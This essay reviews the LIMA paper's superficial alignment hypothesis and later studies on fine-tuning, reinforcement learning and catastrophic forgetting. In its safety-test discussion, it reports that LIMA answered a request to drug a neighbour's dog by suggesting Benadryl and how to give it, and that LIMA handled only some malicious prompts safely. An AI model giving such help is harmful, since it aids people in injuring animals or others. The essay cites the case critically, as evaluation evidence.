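Crowd workers had overrated the imitation models because the models sounded like ChatGPT. LIMA's evaluation also relied mainly on crowd workers, so Wolfe raises the most obvious objection, that its results "are subject to similar limitations". He then reassures readers that LIMA generalizes well and often beats models like Alpaca. But the comparison with Alpaca relied on the same crowd workers, so it can't be used to settle doubts about their judgment.

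Details of the study support Wolfe's worry. Crowd workers judged which answer "best satisfies your needs," and their instructions didn't mention accuracy. Their agreement score was 82 percent, and GPT-4, given the same instructions, scored 78 percent against them. The judgments were fairly consistent, but judges who all reward a confident tone would also agree. One of LIMA's sample conversations contains an error that is easy to miss. Asked to imagine the Apollo 11 landing, the model mentions Neil Armstrong's "famous first step" and, a few sentences later, has Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before Armstrong.

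*MetaAI* is much harsher than Wolfe and calls the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading". Its main complaint is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, neither MMLU for knowledge nor TruthfulQA for common falsehoods, although benchmarks cost far less than human ratings. It also objects to counting ties as successes. It uses a simple statistical model to divide the ties between the two sides, and estimates LIMA's share at 54 percent against DaVinci003, 45 percent against Bard and 29 percent against GPT-4. On those figures, LIMA is a respectable chatbot but clearly behind the best ones of early 2023.

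The post's criticism of the safety test is also convincing. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts (80 percent), but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA suggested Benadryl and explained how to give it. The researchers wrote most of the test prompts themselves and didn't run the safety test on GPT-4, Claude or Bard, so there is no baseline for judging LIMA's score. Wolfe argues that developers use RLHF largely to prevent occasional harmful or false output, and that a preference test on ordinary prompts will mostly miss such output. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can produce a weak response.

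Some LessWrong readers thought the post went too far. One replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. Another pointed out that MMLU measures capabilities, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve.

The second reply is a fair defense of LIMA as a chatbot, but it makes the missing benchmarks more of a problem for the hypothesis. If alignment adds almost no knowledge, LIMA and plain LLaMA 65B should get about the same MMLU score. Zhou and colleagues had both models and could easily have checked this. Gudibande and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found that the imitation models showed no more knowledge than their base models. Their study and OpenAI's exam results are better evidence for the knowledge claim than anything in the LIMA paper.

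The small-data claim holds in a limited form. With a strong base model, 1,000 good examples were enough to produce answers that people often liked, and that they preferred to answers from a model trained on 52,000 weaker examples. They weren't enough for the model to match GPT-4 or reliably refuse malicious requests. Whether 1,000 examples are "sufficient" depends on the purpose, and Zhou and colleagues don't set a standard.

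The format claim has the least support. Deciding whether to help someone drug a neighbor's dog involves recognizing what the person intends, and 13 examples of refusals didn't teach LIMA to do so consistently. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that LIMA needed only a few more examples of the right kind, as it had for conversation, but Zhou and colleagues didn't try adding them.

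## Later tests of the hypothesis and Wolfe's 2026 account of fine-tuning

Two months after the LIMA paper, Meta released Llama 2, aligned with both SFT and RLHF. Wolfe reported in 2023 that Meta began SFT with public instruction data, then collected 27,540 better examples of its own because the public data lacked quality and variety. Adding more examples brought "diminishing benefits". By then the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so Meta moved its annotation effort to comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses, judging helpfulness in some cases and safety in others. With each new batch of judgments, Meta trained a new reward model and ran RLHF again, producing five successive versions of the chat model.

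Wolfe thought the SFT result agreed with LIMA, since a fairly small set of good examples had been enough. But he added that SFT alone "only gets us so far". Helpfulness and safety kept rising through every round of RLHF, as the data grew to over a million judgments. This limits the small-data claim, because more SFT would have added little after 27,540 examples, while RLHF made the model much better aligned. It doesn't count against the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, since Meta was measuring helpfulness and safety rather than knowledge.

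### How much of alignment is style

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of alignment token by token. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave its base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. With Llama 2 7B, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words like "However", "cannot" and "Here". In an answer about dog breeds, "Chihuahua" was already the base model's first choice.

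This method flatters the base model, which gets to continue an answer that the chat model has already started well. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested base models on their own, with a prompt of 1,011 tokens containing general instructions and three sample answers in the style of a chatbot. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factuality and safety:

| Base model | Without examples | With three examples | Developer's fine-tuned version |
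|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, prompting with three examples scored slightly better than the developer's fine-tuning. This is good evidence for the format claim because a prompt changes no weights. But GPT-4 did most of the scoring, and its ratings had reflected style in the tests of imitation models. Lin and colleagues also say that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need fine-tuning.

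Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They trained only the last layer of a Llama 2 base model, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token, to match the chat model's probabilities. They define whatever this recovers as superficial, because the layers that relate words to each other haven't changed.

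| Model | School mathematics, correct (%) | TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 34 | 66 |
| 7B base, new last layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| 13B base, new last layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues calculate that the new layer recovered all of the safety gains, 78 percent of the gains on TruthfulQA and 58 percent of those in mathematics. In a problem about the total cost of some pastries, the model with the new layer set out the steps as neatly as the chat model did, but it added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. Lin and colleagues' analysis would count the wrong digit as one token among dozens, with the same weight as a word like "However".

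The percentages probably overstate how much restyling achieves in general, because Chen and colleagues trained the layer on questions from the same four benchmarks. The perfect safety score may also mislead, because the test contains only harmful questions and a model that refused everything would score just as well. Still, when the researchers used LIMA's data with the 7B base model instead, harmful responses rose from 66 to 84 percent, because LIMA's examples had taught the model to answer but not when to refuse.

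### More examples and new facts

Neither study asked what happens as the fine-tuning dataset grows. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of a single task. The tasks were school mathematics, questions that take several steps to answer, coding, and following instructions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

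**P ∝ D^(1/b)**

Under this law, every doubling of the dataset multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 4, doubling a model's accuracy would take sixteen times as many examples. The researchers also sorted the wrong answers on two of the tasks by type. Formatting errors had stopped falling by the time the dataset reached about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew.

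They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of test problems and the mathematics version 46.5 percent. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the LIMA paper's instructions. It preferred the LIMA version in 84.4 percent of cases and the mathematics version in 0.24 percent, so preference judgments can evidently fail to reflect a threefold difference in accuracy.

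Rising accuracy doesn't prove that SFT creates new abilities, since more examples may just help a model use an old one more reliably. New facts are a cleaner test. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and fine-tuned the model on them. A direct question might ask who had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023, and the matching two-step question would ask who that artist's father is. The training set contained only the direct questions. The researchers tested the base model and a version that they had first fine-tuned on multi-step reasoning:

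| Starting model | Direct, before (%) | Direct, after (%) | Two-step, before (%) | Two-step, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 65 | 12 | 37 |
| Trained on reasoning | 32 | 81 | 27 | 55 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb new knowledge, but the table supports this only weakly. Learning the events raised the base model's two-step score by 25 points and the reasoning-trained model's by 28, so most of the difference between their final scores was there beforehand. The table does show that SFT can teach facts that pretraining didn't supply, and that a model can use some of them in questions it never saw, although both models often invented details about the events. The hypothesis's claim about knowledge therefore at most describes what ordinary alignment datasets do.

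Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend the hypothesis by giving it a precise meaning. They imagine a computer program that has free access to a model's weights θ and must reach a score δ on a task T. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and all of these count toward its length. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that succeeds:

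**C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }**

The hypothesis then becomes that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise require a long one. On school mathematics, a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. None of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6 percent unaided. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4 percent, and much longer ones barely improved on that.

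This gives Vergara-Browne and colleagues an answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. How much information a task needs depends on the score one wants, so accuracy can keep rising with more data even if a decent score takes very little. The answer works, but it weakens the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues had said that knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, whereas the claim that many tasks need only a short program could be true even if post-training taught a model a great deal about other tasks.

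Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3B model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to the score. They take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, post-training also raised the best score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, and its data included the training set for this benchmark. The program lengths are also only upper limits on the shortest possible length, because no method can guarantee finding the shortest program.

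Post-training can also make information harder to reach. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training mostly affects the positions after a text, where the model prepares its answer, and has much less effect on how the model represents the text itself. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, less information was available at the answer position after post-training. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for the representation of text, but not for the model as a whole.

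### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, who has built post-trained models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the LIMA paper gets "some important intuitions right" but that the hypothesis itself is wrong. His own "elicitation theory" is fairly close to it. His theory is that a base model sets most of the final model's potential and post-training draws that potential out, much as a Formula 1 team spends a season improving a car around the same chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training.

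Lambert objects to the word "superficial". He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but says the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, by contrast, can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and improve its results on many other reasoning tests.

He also limits his own theory, which he expects to hold only for light post-training. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million it had used to pretrain the underlying model, and Lambert expects the share to grow. Computing time doesn't show whether a skill is new, since drawing out an existing one may also take a lot of it.

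### Wolfe's question in 2026

In *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, Wolfe discusses how a model can learn a series of new tasks without losing abilities it already has. He does not cite LIMA or retract his 2023 view. He asks what SFT does to a model's existing knowledge rather than where that knowledge came from. The two positions are compatible, since training that adds little knowledge could still destroy a lot of it.

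The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in neural networks as early as 1989. Wolfe argues that reinforcement learning causes much less of it than SFT. He begins by relating the two objectives to the two directions of the KL divergence.

Let p_data(y) be the probability that the source of the training examples gives response y to a prompt, and p_model(y) the probability that the model does. The forward KL divergence puts the data first:

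**Forward KL = Σ p_data(y) log [p_data(y) / p_model(y)]**

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits in two:

**Forward KL = Σ p_data(y) log p_data(y) − Σ p_data(y) log p_model(y)**

The second sum, with its minus sign, is the average of −log p_model(y) over responses from the data, which is the expected SFT loss. The first sum is minus the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the responses are. Rearranging gives:

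**Expected SFT loss = forward KL + entropy of the data**

Training changes the model's weights but not the data, so the entropy of the data is constant. Any change in the weights that lowers the loss therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount, and the same weights minimize both. Suppose the data contain two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the model gives each 0.5. The loss is 0.693, which is the sum of the forward KL (0.368) and the entropy (0.325).

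SFT therefore pushes a model to spread its probability over everything the dataset contains, which Wolfe calls mode-covering.

Reinforcement learning takes its average over the model's own responses instead. Developers usually maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model, p_ref. The best possible solution is p_target(y) = p_ref(y) exp(reward(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting this into the reverse KL gives:

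**KL(p_model ‖ p_target) = log Z − (1/β) × [expected reward − β KL(p_model ‖ p_ref)]**

The expression in square brackets is the reinforcement-learning objective, so maximizing it minimizes the reverse KL. A model trained this way can leave out some good responses as long as the ones it gives earn high rewards. Wolfe calls this mode-seeking and argues that it helps a model keep its old abilities.

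However, the comparison changes two things at once. SFT's target is whatever the dataset contains, while the reinforcement-learning target is a reweighted version of the reference model and so starts out closer to it. The last formula also applies only with the penalty, because β can't be zero. In two of the studies Wolfe describes, removing the penalty didn't increase forgetting, so this derivation can't be the full explanation.

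### Seven tasks in a row

Wolfe's first study is by Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence, without returning to earlier data. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end. GRPO, RLOO and ReMax are reinforcement-learning algorithms:

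| Training | Average final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – |
| SFT, in sequence | 54.0 | 10.4 |
| ReMax, in sequence | 53.9 | 3.8 |
| RLOO, in sequence | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, in sequence | 60.0 | 2.3 |
| SFT on all seven tasks together | 62.9 | – |

The model's accuracy on the first task, ScienceQA, was 90.5 percent before this training and ended at 76.1 percent with SFT and 93.0 percent with GRPO. Its score on MMMU, a broad test of general ability that uses questions with images, fell from 52.1 to 40.1 percent after SFT and rose to 54.2 percent after GRPO.

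The averages don't show that SFT scored higher than GRPO on the last two tasks. It scored 62.2 percent to GRPO's 41.3 on the sixth, and 58.2 to 54.2 on the seventh, which no later training could erase. ReMax forgot little but was no better than SFT on average, so remembering old tasks doesn't guarantee a better model overall. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT, which let each update change the weights more. Wolfe says in a footnote that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting in SFT, so the higher rate may explain some of the gap.

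### Learning from the model's own answers

Later experiments in the post separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Howard Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on one task and measured how much worse they became at others. According to Wolfe, SFT on a larger model's answers lowered accuracy on the other tasks by nearly 30 percent in some cases, while reinforcement learning lowered it by less than 1 percent for the Qwen models. When the researchers ran ordinary SFT on responses that the model itself had produced during reinforcement learning, most of the difference in forgetting disappeared.

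Having the model write fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data worked nearly as well, but using only answers it wrote before training did not. The result depended on the data being on-policy, or close to it.

*RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, reports the same result for SFT on on-policy data. It also reports that, across methods, a model forgot more the further its output on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. In a small experiment with images, the researchers built an SFT dataset that minimized this divergence, and SFT on it did better than reinforcement learning.

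Severe forgetting comes from training on examples that are far from what the model would have generated, not from the SFT loss by itself. Diao and colleagues (2026) found that the most harmful tokens are those where the model strongly predicts one word but the example contains another. These tokens produce large updates, and leaving them out of the loss greatly reduced forgetting. This complicates Wolfe's 2023 advice to collect high-quality examples, because an expert's answer can be excellent and still be very unlike the model's own.

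Wolfe doesn't conclude that developers should drop SFT. He writes that models trained with SFT in *Retaining by Doing* did better on the target task than those trained with reinforcement learning, so developers have to balance learning new skills against keeping old ones. The passage he quotes from the paper contradicts this, reporting "comparable or higher" performance on the target task for reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues' results for the last two tasks fit Wolfe's description better.

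SFT may also have to come before reinforcement learning. In *From Atomic to Composite* (2025), Cheng and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on invented biographies, with questions that required it to combine several relationships. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine simple reasoning skills in new ways, but only after SFT had taught it those skills. Such skills go beyond the style and format that Wolfe said in 2023 alignment mainly teaches, though he doesn't remark on the difference. He cautions that all these experiments are simple stand-ins for learning in the real world.

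### Forgetting in released models

Developers rarely train a model on one narrow task after another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied widely used training pipelines, testing nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterward. An average score can hide these losses because it stays the same if the model gets one question newly wrong and another newly right.

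They also corrected for lucky guesses. On a question with k options, the share of answers that should change from right to wrong by chance is:

**Chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)**

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 percent, the researchers subtract 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2 percent of the questions, from the count.

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clearly improved performance in mathematics. Training base models to reason produced larger gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was again mostly low, but the losses on culture were large. Larger models tended to forget less. In reasoning training, SFT and reinforcement learning produced such similar results that Harmon and colleagues didn't report them separately.

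That is a milder picture than Wolfe's, probably in large part because the studies differ in design. The studies in his post compare methods under controlled conditions, often on narrow data that make forgetting more likely. Harmon and colleagues compare finished models whose developers chose the data and settings to work well, so their results show what users are likely to get but don't isolate the effect of SFT. They also warn that when a model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, the fact may still be in its weights even though the model no longer produces it when asked.
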